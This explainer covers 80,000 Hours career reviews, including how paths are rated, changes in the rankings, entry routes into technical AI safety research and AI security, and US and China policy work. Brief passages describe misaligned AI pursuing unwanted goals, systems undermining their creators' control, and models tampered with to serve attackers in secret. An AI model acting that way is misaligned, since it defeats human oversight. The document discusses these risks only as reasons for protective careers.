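# 80,000 Hours career reviews on AI safety research, AI governance and related work

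## What a career review is and how 80,000 Hours rates a career path

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good with their careers. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. It is part of the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to help others as much as they can. According to *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours* (2026), it now concentrates on the dangers of advanced AI, such as systems that seek power for goals of their own, small groups that use AI to take control of a country, and pandemics that AI makes easier to engineer. It runs a website, a podcast, a video channel, a job board, a headhunting service and one-to-one advising, aimed at English-speaking students and professionals, typically between 18 and 45. Arden Koehler wrote in a May 2026 hiring notice that it had recently grown to 50 staff.

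### What a review contains

A career review is a web guide to one line of work. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* has the usual layout. It opens with a summary of a few sentences, lists of pros and cons, and "key facts on fit", such as the fact that most federal jobs require US citizenship. Two short verdicts follow, a recommendation label and a review status that shows how deep the investigation behind the review was. The body covers why the work could matter, who would do well in it, how it could do harm, which organisations to aim for and how to get in. Some reviews also cover pay and include rough tests of ability. The 80,000 Hours index for August 2026 lists about seventy reviews, including ones on nursing, web design and actuarial science as well as AI.

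80,000 Hours uses problem profiles to argue that a problem, such as factory farming or extreme concentration of power, deserves attention. Its career reviews mostly take that argument as given. The career review *AI safety technical research*, for example, briefly states the case that AI could cause a catastrophe, refers doubtful readers to the problem profile, and concedes that if the sceptics are right, working on another issue may be a better use of a career.

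The job board lists vacancies, so it is narrower in scope than a career review and goes out of date sooner. In one-to-one advising, a staff member discusses one person's options and may introduce them to employers or funders. A web guide cannot do this, which matters because much of a career path's rating depends on facts about the reader.

### The parts of a rating

A rating starts with the problem. 80,000 Hours compares problems by their importance (how much good it would do to solve them), their tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and their neglectedness (how few people and resources they already have). The three fit together as a product:

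good done per extra worker = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra worker)

The brackets stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the middle terms cancel. Neglectedness matters because one more person makes a bigger proportional difference to a small field. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of control over the future. One recruit would increase that workforce by about 0.33%. If the field had 3,000 people and nothing else changed, the same recruit would increase it by about 0.033% and do a tenth as much good.

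In the technical research review, 80,000 Hours calls the field "highly neglected", based on that 2022 estimate, and "moderately tractable", though with great uncertainty. By 2026 it estimated that a few thousand people were working on the risks of advanced AI as a whole. The two counts cover different groups, but the figure of 300 is still not a reliable guide to how neglected technical research is today.

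The next factor is the path's contribution, meaning how much a job of this kind can help solve the problem. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs help people the most?* gives the example of Karl Landsteiner, whose discovery of blood groups made hundreds of millions of operations possible, far more than any surgeon could perform. Some paths contribute by enabling other people's work. *Building the field of AI safety* makes this case for recruiting and training newcomers, citing BlueDot Impact, a small organisation whose courses have helped thousands of people learn about AI safety and look for jobs in it.

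80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* roughly defines personal fit as a person's chance of excelling in a particular job. EA Forum Wiki's *Personal fit* defines it more precisely as a person's productivity in the job divided by the average productivity of the other candidates likely to take it. Someone who would finish three useful projects where the usual hire would finish two has a fit of 1.5. The comparison with other candidates is important because a competent person who displaces an equally competent person has changed little, however good the job is.

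Career capital is anything that makes later work more effective, such as skills, credentials, contacts and savings. It can justify taking a job that does little good in itself. For example, 80,000 Hours advises people who want to become congressional staff that a job with the minority party can still be worth having, because the party may win the next election.

All of this feeds into expected impact, the good a path would do in each possible outcome, weighted by the chance of that outcome. In *China-related AI safety and governance*, 80,000 Hours thinks the median person on this path will have little impact, because four separate conditions must all hold, but it recommends the path because the impact would be very large if they did. Suppose, for illustration, that the conditions are independent and each has an even chance of holding, so that all four hold one time in sixteen. A career that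 does 160 units of good in that case and none otherwise has an expected impact of 10 units, twice that of a career that does 5 units for certain, but fifteen in sixteen of the people who choose it will achieve nothing. 80,000 Hours adds that it does not take such calculations literally, and that it avoids breaking common-sense moral rules for the sake of a larger total. A ranking by expected impact still does not measure how likely a person is to do some good, which matters to readers who want to be fairly sure of doing so.

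### Ranking with fit held fixed

In the September 2025 version of its career reviews page, 80,000 Hours ranked eleven paths "roughly" by expected impact, "holding personal fit for each fixed". This means the ranking compares how much good people would do in each path if they were all equally well suited to their paths. It doesn't account for a particular reader's strengths and weaknesses, such as being very good at running an office but bad at drafting policy.

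Fit can easily reverse the order. If one path is worth 10 units at ordinary fit and another is worth 6, a person with a fit of 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second does 5 units of good in the first and 9 in the second. (These numbers are invented. 80,000 Hours attaches none to its ranking, so nobody can tell from it whether first place beats sixth by a factor of two or of twenty.)

Jobs within a path also differ, and 80,000 Hours warns that the best jobs in a lower-ranked path will often be better than most jobs in a higher-ranked one. This fits its view that impact is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people or jobs account for much of the total. Suppose a higher-ranked path has nine jobs worth 5 units of impact and one worth 100, while a lower-ranked path has nine jobs worth 2 units and one worth 60. The averages are 14.5 and 7.8, so the ranking is correct, but the best job in the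 lower path is still worth twelve times as much as the typical job in the higher one. Someone with a job offer therefore doesn't learn much from the rank of its path. 80,000 Hours suggests using the list to find ideas and then narrowing them down mainly by fit.

### Labels and review statuses

The label and the status are easy to run together, and they measure different things. Four reviews show the range.

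| Review | Recommendation label | Review status | Who the label is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety technical research | Recommended | Medium-depth | People well suited to the work |
| AI policy in the US government | Recommended | Medium-depth | People well suited to the work |
| AI security | Recommended for those with security experience | In-depth | People who have security experience or can gain it quickly |
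| China-related AI safety and governance | Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent | Shallow | People whose fit is especially good |

80,000 Hours gives technical research and US government policy the same two ratings. It thinks either may be the best option available for a well-suited reader, and it has looked into each with moderate care.

80,000 Hours' *AI security* is the most deeply investigated of the four reviews, and its recommendation is narrower than the plain "Recommended". The qualified wording was already in the June 2026 version and had not changed by October. More research led to a more specific verdict here, so a reader can put some trust in the restriction. An experienced security engineer should take the path very seriously, and a newcomer should check how fast they could learn the skills.

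The China review has the weakest pair of ratings, "Sometimes recommended" and "Shallow", so it calls for more care. "Sometimes recommended" sets a higher bar for fit, and "Shallow" means that 80,000 Hours has done less to check whether that bar is right. The organisation's older and broader guide, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, is rated "Recommended" and has a medium-depth status, even though the two reviews cover overlapping work.

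A path's shallow status is better read as a sign that its value is still uncertain than as a low rating. Limited investigation once kept information security off 80,000 Hours' list of priority paths. In an audio article on options outside that list, 80,000 Hours said the field might be as promising for many people as the priority paths, but that it had not investigated the field much and was still unsure. It later added the field to the list. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* explains that security skills looked key to problems that are extremely important, neglected and tractable.

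Some evidence in both reviews is several years older than their updates, which the verdicts don't show. 80,000 Hours first published the technical research review in June 2023 and updated it in August 2024, but its pay figure dates from 2020. The China review was updated in February 2026 but still includes an estimate that about 100 people worked full time on coordination between China and the West in 2021.

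### How the ranking changed, 2018 to 2026

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years its list of careers was much more mixed. In 2018 it presented ten "priority paths" in *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*, and described them as extremely competitive. The ten included research on biological risks, expertise on China, decision-making psychology, and quantitative trading for people who would give away much of their pay.

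By April 2024, 80,000 Hours ranked technical AI safety research first on its list and AI governance and policy second. In August it reversed the order. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) announced the change and gave nine reasons. Several concern the state of the field. Governance jobs were multiplying, governments seemed readier to act, the field was less developed than technical research, and people with strong technical records were already moving into it. Experts had become keen on "technical AI governance", which uses technical knowledge to shape policy, for example on the computing power needed to train AI. Policy jobs inside AI companies looked more influential than before, and the industry had begun to resist regulation. The other reasons concern what governance can achieve. It can address misuse and lasting totalitarian rule as well as AI systems with the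 wrong goals, it may buy time for safety research, and even a technical breakthrough would need rules to ensure that developers use it.

That last argument also supports technical research, since rules that require safe systems are of little use until somebody knows how to build them, so it isn't enough on its own to rank governance first. The points about the state of the field are stronger, because an extra person probably changes more in a young field with many vacancies. They will also become outdated soonest, because a field that hires fast becomes less neglected. 80,000 Hours qualified the change by writing that technical research would still easily be many people's best option, and that some work could go under either heading.

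The larger change came in April 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade and that it had a chance to influence the outcome before laws and norms settle. It would keep existing pages on other subjects online and continue to list other jobs on its job board, though with a higher bar, but would more or less stop publishing new articles unrelated to AGI. 80,000 Hours called this a bet and acknowledged that some people would reject it because they expect AGI later, think it less dangerous, or prefer an adviser that covers many causes.

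In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed the forecast in its announcement from "AGI by 2030" to "within the next decade". It explained that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but that neither period has more than a 50% chance. It still concentrates on AGI, and one effect is that comparisons across causes are getting weaker. 80,000 Hours is doing new research on AI paths, but a reader who compares one with a career in global health, for example, has to rely on older research for the global health career.

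The ranked list of September 2025 still mixed causes. Governance and technical research came first, followed by biosecurity, information security, AI hardware and China-related work, and the remaining five included grantmaking and nuclear weapons. During 2026, 80,000 Hours gave AI careers their own group in the site's menu. An earlier version of the group, on an 80,000 Hours page, had six paths. By June 2026, 80,000 Hours had added AI safety advocacy and macrostrategy research, which deals with large and ill-defined questions about where advanced AI may lead. *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, also from 80,000 Hours, argues for advocacy on the grounds that papers on AI risk do not guarantee that the right people will act on them. By September, the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* also included grantmaking for AI safety, bringing the total to nine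 paths, and the same nine were listed in November.

Governance still comes first in that menu and technical research second, but the menu is not presented as a ranking. In mid-2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* instead marked some paths as a "key bottleneck", including technical governance and scaling organisations (helping effective groups grow many times larger). The other paths followed in alphabetical order, with technical research between advocacy and China-related work.

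## Technical research and AI security: the roles, the tests of fit and the ways in

Technical AI safety researchers try to make AI systems safe by changing how people build, train and test them. In its career review of the field, 80,000 Hours attributes the worst risks largely to misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals people do not want. A powerful misaligned system might carry out plans that leave people with little influence over the future. Methods that prevent this behavior would remove the danger at its source, and related research can make models harder to use for dangerous purposes.

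Such a method must leave the system about as useful as less safe rivals, or companies will have a reason not to adopt it, and it must keep working as systems become more capable. These requirements are part of why 80,000 Hours expects solutions to be hard to find.

The argument doesn't require catastrophe to be likely. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, commented on the career review before publication. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, he said he knew of no compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He still thinks it plausible enough to justify a lot of work.

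Disagreement within the field weakens the case for entering it more than the difficulty of the problem does. 80,000 Hours warns that whatever researchers work on, some of their colleagues will probably think it useless, and that some people believe certain approaches make a catastrophe more likely. A researcher who chooses the wrong approach could do harm rather than just fail to help, and a newcomer is badly placed to judge which approaches are wrong.

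### Experiments, theorems and who leads them

80,000 Hours divides technical AI safety research by method and by role. Empirical researchers run experiments on current AI systems, while theoretical researchers use concepts and mathematics to reason about future ones. In both kinds of research, leads propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, while contributors focus on carrying out the research.

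| Role | Main work | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical contributor | Writing code, running experiments on models, fixing what breaks | Very strong programming and software engineering |
| Empirical lead | Choosing experiments, interpreting results, managing people | Research taste (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing), theoretical understanding, usually a PhD |
| Theoretical contributor | Proving theorems, working through how a hypothetical system would behave | Very strong maths or theoretical computer science |
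| Theoretical lead | Framing problems and proposing new mathematical frameworks | The same, plus deep knowledge of AI safety and usually a PhD |

An empirical team might test whether a new model has a dangerous ability, as the nonprofit METR did with GPT-4. Another might work on interpretability, the study of why a model does what it does, and try to describe in human terms how a chess-playing system learned the game. A theorist usually starts with a property that a safe system should have, then looks for an algorithm that has it or a way to check whether a given system does. One well-known theoretical problem, "eliciting latent knowledge", is how to get an AI system to report honestly what it knows.

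Theoretical jobs are scarcer, especially for contributors. 80,000 Hours names the Alignment Research Center as the main nonprofit with theoretical roles and guesses that most of the others are in universities, such as PhD places. It thinks leads probably have more impact in general, but that personal fit matters more than the type of role.

The work of researchers and engineers overlaps more than the table suggests. Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) that experiments on large models ran on hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom code, so even a first prototype was an engineering job. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying how models learned, and one of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs communicate. Jones thought many engineers expected an engineering job to mean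 tidying up researchers' prototypes, so they applied for research posts and did worse because employers weren't judging them on their best skills.

Demand has since moved further towards engineering, at least at Google DeepMind. Shah told Wiblin that his team mostly knows what it wants to do but struggles to get it done. Gemini, the company's main model, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed and fluency in many languages, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly upset any of them. Compared with two years earlier, the team therefore has more need for people who will implement an obvious improvement, and less for people who want to find the ideal one and write a paper about it. This is one team, and it was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time, but the shift is somewhat encouraging for strong engineers with no publications.

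### Tests of fit

80,000 Hours reports several rough tests of fit, most of them from employers. For research engineers, Google DeepMind's safety team asked whether a candidate could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. That means rebuilding the system the paper describes and getting similar results, often when the text omits important details. Someone who could do this and shared the team's interests would probably get an interview.

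For software engineers, the test is whether they could add a complex new feature to a major machine-learning library (shared code for building neural networks, such as PyTorch), or fix a very serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. The test comes from Jones, who chose it because it closely resembles the daily work of engineers at Anthropic. Jones also asked people for their thoughts on AI and the future and looked for a nuanced answer, but 80,000 Hours leaves this second part out of its list.

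One reader objected to Jones that people need to know a library well before they can think of a worthwhile improvement. The bug-fixing version mostly avoids this problem, since large libraries keep public lists of known bugs. AI agents can now write much of the code that both employers' tests call for, so candidates who want to learn about their own ability should do a good part of the work unaided.

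For theoretical research, the test of general ability is whether the reader could have got into a top-10 PhD programme in maths or theoretical computer science if they had spent their undergraduate years aiming for one. This includes people who were able enough but wanted something else at 20, though it also makes it easy for readers to overestimate themselves. 80,000 Hours also lists the Alignment Research Center's criteria, which are easier to check. They include having ideas about open problems in the field and experience of designing algorithms or proving theorems.

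The test of fit for aspiring research leads is the most conventional, since the vast majority of leads have a PhD. 80,000 Hours estimates that getting into a top-20 machine-learning PhD programme requires something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

### A software engineer's way in

Suppose an engineer has a computer science degree and has spent six years building payment systems, but has never trained a neural network. She was a decent maths student but would not have got into a top doctoral programme, so she can set theoretical research aside.

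Her next step is to try the library test before she studies anything, because it mostly measures skills she already has. She picks a serious open bug in PyTorch and works on it in the evenings for a couple of months, about as many hours as a few weeks of full-time work. If she fixes the bug, she should start applying, because 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for empirical contributor roles right away, even without a background in machine learning. If she fails because her software engineering is too weak, a job at a big technology company or a promising startup would help her more than a course on AI.

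If instead she copes with the code but doesn't understand what it is for, she needs to learn machine learning. The most detailed plan is still 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), by Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Google Brain. After an introductory course, the learner picks one subfield, reads a few dozen of its key papers and rebuilds a few of the algorithms they depend on. Breadth and original ideas don't matter at this stage. Olsson also suggests writing to the team the learner hopes to join, since its manager may be able to say which skills are not worth the time.

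Olsson puts the minimum for the rebuilding stage at 200 hours. In the discussion under Jones's post, the estimate for someone who already knows the maths is a few months of full-time work, or roughly 500 hours. At ten hours a week, our engineer would need five months to a year. 80,000 Hours advises her to get feedback before spending more than about 100 hours reproducing papers, and to publish her code as proof that she did the work.

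Daniel Ziegler did it faster. In January 2018 he was a strong programmer who knew only the basics of machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, then head of OpenAI's safety team, what to study, and spent about six full-time weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. According to 80,000 Hours, he and a housemate read 20 to 30 papers and built a handful of algorithms, each of which took two to ten days, and tested them on simple control problems and then on Atari games. OpenAI then hired him, and 80,000 Hours contrasted the six weeks with the six years his PhD might have taken.

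Ziegler's preparation is a very good example of what to practise, but it is a poor guide to other people's chances of getting an offer, because he had already won a place on a PhD programme at Stanford, could study full time and had advice from the person running the team. Olsson's guide has no figures on people who prepared in the same way and got no offer.

An engineer who isn't hired for safety work can join a training programme or take an ordinary machine-learning job. 80,000 Hours thinks such a job is the best way to become a good machine-learning engineer, and that leading AI companies are probably the best places to do it. It also warns that this may mean helping to build the systems it worries about.

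### How the guide grew, and what has gone out of date

The earliest version of this advice, Jan Leike's *AI safety syllabus* (2016), was for students. It is mostly a list of textbooks on machine learning, statistics, game theory and logic, with tips on choosing a degree and a thesis supervisor. Leike called a PhD "generally an excellent idea" and said it was usually a prerequisite for a research job. He advised students to build expertise in their own area and turn to safety later, perhaps in the last year or two of the doctorate.

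Two years later, Olsson's guide added a second route, through engineering, because safety teams had begun to run experiments and needed people to build them. 80,000 Hours' short 2021 career review covered both routes but still gave a PhD as the usual first step, with engineering as a good alternative. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote in a note added to Olsson's guide that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that newcomers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied.

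80,000 Hours published the full review in June 2023, drawing heavily on a guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith. It wrote that many technical roles do not need a PhD and that some research leads start as contributors. It also added the tests of fit, the list of employers and the step-by-step advice that are still online. Over seven years, the advice had changed from planning a degree to helping working adults find out whether they could start soon, which suits our engineer much better than Leike's syllabus.

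That text was still online in August 2026, though parts of it are out of date. Its 2022 estimate of 300 researchers was very uncertain, and 80,000 Hours gave a 90% range of 76 to 536 full-time workers. By September 2025, organisations doing technical safety research employed roughly 600 people full time, not counting many academics and others who do similar work under another name. The field therefore has at least twice as many people as the old estimate suggests.

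The $222,000 pay figure is weaker still. It is the 2020 median for all software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area, taken from Levels.fyi, and not for safety researchers specifically. 80,000 Hours thinks it may be too low for AI jobs and guesses that universities pay less than companies or nonprofits. Salary ranges in current job adverts would be more informative.

80,000 Hours' division of roles has dated less than its smaller details about particular employers, which also need checking. It describes the Alignment Research Center's hiring as of 2023, and its example of OpenAI's well-known models is GPT-4, now several generations old.

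### From protecting organisations to protecting AI

In 2019, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser made a case for security careers in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). Their employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 without success. They argued that hackers, including states, would try to steal the most advanced AI. A theft could give the technology to reckless actors, and the fear of theft could push developers to release systems before checking them properly. They guessed that there was work for 3 to 15 security specialists focused on such risks at the time, and that there would more likely than not be work for over 25 within ten years.

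Jarrah Bloomfield's January 2023 review for 80,000 Hours is much more general. It opens with the forged email that let Russian hackers into the account of Hillary Clinton's campaign chair in 2016, and it covers protecting any organisation that does important work, including AI companies, biology laboratories, charitable funders and governments. A beginner could enter the field through a computing degree or a junior job in IT support, perhaps with a certificate, and then spend a few years learning at an organisation with good security.

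Readers questioned whether these organisations needed people who shared their goals or could simply hire ordinary professionals. A reply in the discussion below Bloomfield's review gave two examples. Contractors for a company with altruistic goals wrote a security policy instructing staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale, although sales were not why it wanted security. The head of security at a large technology firm, asked how AI startups should deal with the risk of their technology being stolen, suggested that they buy insurance. These anecdotes show that ordinary advice can overlook why an organisation wants security. But one questioner replied that a few specialists could teach contractors what matters. If so, the field would need fewer people who share its goals than the review implies.

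When 80,000 Hours made information security a priority path in April 2023, it said the personal risk was low because people who never found a high-impact job would still have valuable skills. It cited a US government projection that jobs for security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. That projection predates AI models that can find serious software flaws themselves, so security work is a less certain fallback than it looked in 2023.

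The 2026 replacement begins with those models. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Mythos because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it first to a small group of partners so they could fix such flaws. The Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the whole previous year. 80,000 Hours accepts that the exact risks are in dispute and that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. Its main, broader argument is that many of the worst outcomes from AI would start with a security failure, and few of the people trying to prevent them have worked in security.

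The new review covers three kinds of work. The first is protecting AI from outsiders, who might steal a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or tamper with its training so that it secretly serves them. The second is limiting the harm a misaligned AI system could do. The third is verification, which means checking that companies and governments keep to rules and agreements about AI, for instance by tracking powerful chips so that nobody can train a large model in secret. Bloomfield's review covered little of this third kind of work. Verification ties security to policy, because countries are unlikely to agree to slow down if they cannot check on one another.

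### Who can enter AI security

The technical research review encourages programmers to learn about AI. In AI security, 80,000 Hours argues that the scarce skill is security, partly because the AI knowledge most of these jobs require is largely conceptual and people can teach it to themselves or learn it at work. A "security mindset", the habit of looking at a system as an attacker would, takes years of practice, and AI specialists don't have that long if the problems are as urgent as 80,000 Hours believes. It adds that most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience, and that some have reinvented ideas security engineers already used.

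80,000 Hours offers no hiring data for this, but Zabel and Muehlhauser's search is consistent with it. Senior professionals repeatedly told them that talented security people could choose among prestigious jobs with six- or seven-figure salaries. A small nonprofit with unusual needs found it hard to compete. 80,000 Hours now reports that even nonprofits can offer salaries comparable to those of other security jobs, which removes one of those obstacles.

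The shortage is worst in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. 80,000 Hours says that people with both deep security experience and a good understanding of how modern machine learning works are also scarce. It tells people in any of these groups that they are closer to qualified than almost anyone starting from scratch. Managers are also in demand, because the field has far more junior people than senior ones.

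80,000 Hours therefore advises experienced professionals to apply now. They can read about AI or meet people in the field in the meantime, but 80,000 Hours doesn't want them to delay applying until they have done so. If our engineer had spent her six years defending payment systems from attack instead of building them, she could skip most of the study plan above and apply this month.

80,000 Hours suggests that early-career readers quickly become expert in one narrow subfield, such as a single method of verifying hardware, or join a competitive research fellowship such as MATS or Astra, or work with a leading academic group. It tells them to start as soon as they can.

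This is nearly the opposite of Bloomfield's 2023 advice to beginners. He recommended spending a few years somewhere with experienced colleagues and warned that small high-impact organisations might be unable to train them. That warning still applies, since 80,000 Hours itself lists as downsides that many AI safety organisations are small and have few staff who know security, and that newcomers may get little management or feedback. A senior engineer can work under those conditions, but a graduate might spend two years there without learning what good security looks like. Beginners who take the faster route should therefore first find out who would check their work.

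## AI policy and China-related work: the roles, who can enter and what impact depends on

Competition gives AI developers commercial reasons to neglect safety and security, and policy work aims to change or override those reasons. In its 2023 review of AI governance, 80,000 Hours gave this work several aims. Rules could stop companies from deploying systems that pose a direct threat of catastrophe, and agreements could calm arms races between companies or countries. Governments could also slow development if it outran people's ability to control the systems.

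80,000 Hours distinguished six kinds of AI policy work. Government staff draft, pass and enforce rules, and researchers work out which rules would help. Policy staff inside AI companies make sure the company obeys the law and shape its practices, for example by getting outsiders to test its models. Advocates and lobbyists press governments and companies to act, auditors check that companies comply, and others try to get countries to coordinate. 80,000 Hours thought moving between these kinds of work during a career could be an advantage.

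### From one review to several

80,000 Hours estimated in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* that in 2021 perhaps 20 to 50 people worked full time on technical safety and only a handful studied AI policy with a long-term perspective. Research jobs were very competitive, and 80,000 Hours suggested that applicants would typically need to be able to get into a top-10 graduate school. There was more room in policy jobs, perhaps for hundreds of people, and almost any entry-level job in government or politics would do as a first step.

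By June 2023, ChatGPT had led politicians to pay attention to AI. 80,000 Hours wrote that governments had few concrete proposals ready to adopt, and that developing more should be a high priority. It described a standard government career, in which people start at a fairly low level and work their way up, and an alternative in which specialists move between government, think tanks and industry.

80,000 Hours updated the review in August 2024, the same month it ranked governance above technical research. The summary Cody Fenwick read in the audio version hardly differs from the 2023 one and repeats the warning to be very careful not to make the threats worse. 80,000 Hours was still sending readers to this general review in June 2026 while it prepared separate ones on policy research and the US government. Both are now online.

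The biggest change is in what 80,000 Hours considers scarce. In 2023 it stressed the lack of proposals, but it now thinks the harder part is often getting them through government and making them work.

80,000 Hours still recommends research to some people. The main example in its *AI policy and strategy research* is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that began work on AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. A few years later its researchers were testifying to Congress on the subject, and its founding director became an adviser to the president. But several experts told 80,000 Hours that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless, and even when a policy passes, it is hard to know whether a particular paper made a difference. CSET is a success chosen with hindsight, so we can't infer from it how often such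 research influences policy. 80,000 Hours suggests that newcomers test their fit before committing to this work, by writing analyses of AI policy and asking people with good judgement for feedback. Anyone who gets little encouragement after a month or so should look for a mentor or a team instead of continuing alone.

### Why implementation may be the bottleneck

80,000 Hours uses the American opioid epidemic to argue for government work. Voters wanted federal action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. Deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescription drugs, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. In a recent poll, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 80,000 Hours fears that this demand could also produce laws that fail to address the danger.

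The opioid example doesn't quite support the conclusion. Officials may have carried out the laws well, but the laws had the wrong target by the time they took effect, which is at least as much a failure of ideas as of implementation. The argument is more convincing given how broadly 80,000 Hours defines implementation, which includes drafting wording that holds up, settling disputes between agencies and turning a law into rules that a regulator can enforce. Every successful idea needs somebody to do this work, and most of it has to happen inside government.

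A better example is SB-53, California's AI safety law, which 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* covers in detail. In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill that would have required safety tests before release and made companies liable for certain harms. The governor vetoed it seven months later and set up a panel, which suggested transparency and protection for whistleblowers instead. Wiener wrote a new bill based on those suggestions, limited it to the largest companies and dropped a requirement for outside audits. The governor signed it in September 2025. How much regulation the governor would accept decided the outcome. The law was much weaker than the first bill, so a staffer who gets a bill passed has not necessarily reduced the risk by much.

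Advocacy groups helped write and promote both bills. AI safety leaders in one survey called advocacy the most under-resourced part of their field relative to its importance, but 80,000 Hours recommends it only to people who are an especially good fit. It is cautious partly because there are few jobs and because it is hard to know who deserves credit for a law that several groups supported.

### Getting into the US government

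80,000 Hours focuses on the US because the federal government has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and key parts of the supply chain for AI chips. Federal agencies have political appointees, who shape strategy and usually leave with the president who chose them, and civil servants, who stay on.

80,000 Hours now generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior one. This differs clearly from its advice in 2021 and 2023. It makes exceptions for people who have a lot of relevant experience from elsewhere and for fairly senior civil servants.

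The value of this advice depends on when AGI arrives. Someone who joins an agency in 2027 and takes twelve years to reach a senior post will get there in 2039. By then, on 80,000 Hours' view of AI progress, many of the most important decisions may already have been made. A reader who expects AGI in 2060 has much less reason to avoid the civil service.

Careers can advance faster in Congress. A strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years, and most jobs require few formal credentials, according to 80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*. But interns spend much of their time answering phones, and staff often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session. Staff commonly start in a member's personal office, where they handle many subjects, then move to a committee, where staff do more of the work on legislation. As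 a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours thinks Senate offices matter more than House offices and the majority party's staff have more influence than the minority's. Fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress are another quick way to enter. State governments are easier to enter than federal ones and often move faster, but Congress can override their laws.

Most federal jobs require US citizenship. Green card holders can get some jobs in Congress, though with more difficulty, and many think tanks hire foreigners.

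Party ties also limit people's options. Nearly all jobs in Congress are partisan, and 80,000 Hours warns that someone who has worked for a party, or even donated to it, is effectively tied to it for many jobs. They may also be shut out of political appointments while the other party holds the White House. This is a drawback of its advice. Beginners can gain influence sooner in Congress than in the civil service, but they have to choose a party first, and they can lose much of the time they saved if the president changes or their party loses its majority.

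Intelligence work, many defence jobs and most White House jobs require a security clearance, which can take several months to more than a year. Current use of illegal drugs generally rules an applicant out. This includes marijuana, even in states that have legalised it, because it is still illegal under federal law. A student who might want one of these jobs needs to know this years before applying.

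### How policy work can do harm

80,000 Hours thinks people in the US government are more likely to do harm by accident than people in most other governance jobs. Even a small government policy can make a big difference, and a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report. An official might link AI safety to one ideological camp, making the issue easier for opponents to dismiss. They might give the impression that somebody is managing the risks when nobody is, or suppress technology that would have been extremely beneficial. In 2023 the organisation also listed pushing one policy at the expense of a better one, talking about AI in ways that raise tension between countries, and setting precedents that dangerous people could exploit later.

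Congressional staff risk making AI safety partisan because they must work for one party or the other, and 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how they can keep it from looking like their own party's cause. One way is to work on bills with sponsors from both parties. 80,000 Hours describes two recent ones, on testing AI models for severe risks and on protecting whistleblowers. It also cites a poll in which 51% of voters trusted neither party on AI, 19% trusted the Democrats and 18% trusted the Republicans, so neither party had a clear lead in trust at the time.

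80,000 Hours says that, to avoid doing harm, people should ideally rule out any course of action that might have a big negative impact. It also advises them to get training, build a network, learn from the field's experience and take on projects that match their abilities and influence. Its longer 2023 list included avoiding actions that are hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours left this out in 2026, which is odd, since the difficulty of reversing policies is one of its reasons for worrying about government work in particular. A staffer could still follow this advice, for instance by proposing rules that expire unless Congress renews them.

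80,000 Hours warns advocates that one badly run meeting with a lawmaker's staff can cause other groups to lose access. It also warns that advocates who are too cautious can play down a serious danger or waste an opportunity.

### Jobs in China and jobs about China

A country that slows its AI development for safety bears all the disadvantages of the delay but shares the benefits with the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours therefore expects countries to do too little unless they coordinate, and thinks the US and China matter most. It sees some willingness to coordinate in China. A Chinese framework for AI governance published in 2025 acknowledges that people could lose control of AI, and leading Chinese scientists agreed at a meeting in Shanghai that year that some systems can already undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The evidence of interest has improved since 80,000 Hours'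 older version, *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, which relied partly on a 2020 survey of 49 Chinese AI researchers. Official documents and joint statements still don't show what China would give up in an agreement.

The updated review covers jobs on both sides.

| Job | Where | Language and citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at an AI company or university | China | Strong Chinese usually needed; China is trying to attract more foreigners |
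| Governance researcher at a think tank or university | China | Chinese citizenship matters most here, because the state backs most of these institutions |
| Policy adviser at a Chinese AI company | China | Strong Chinese usually needed; some jobs also require legal training |
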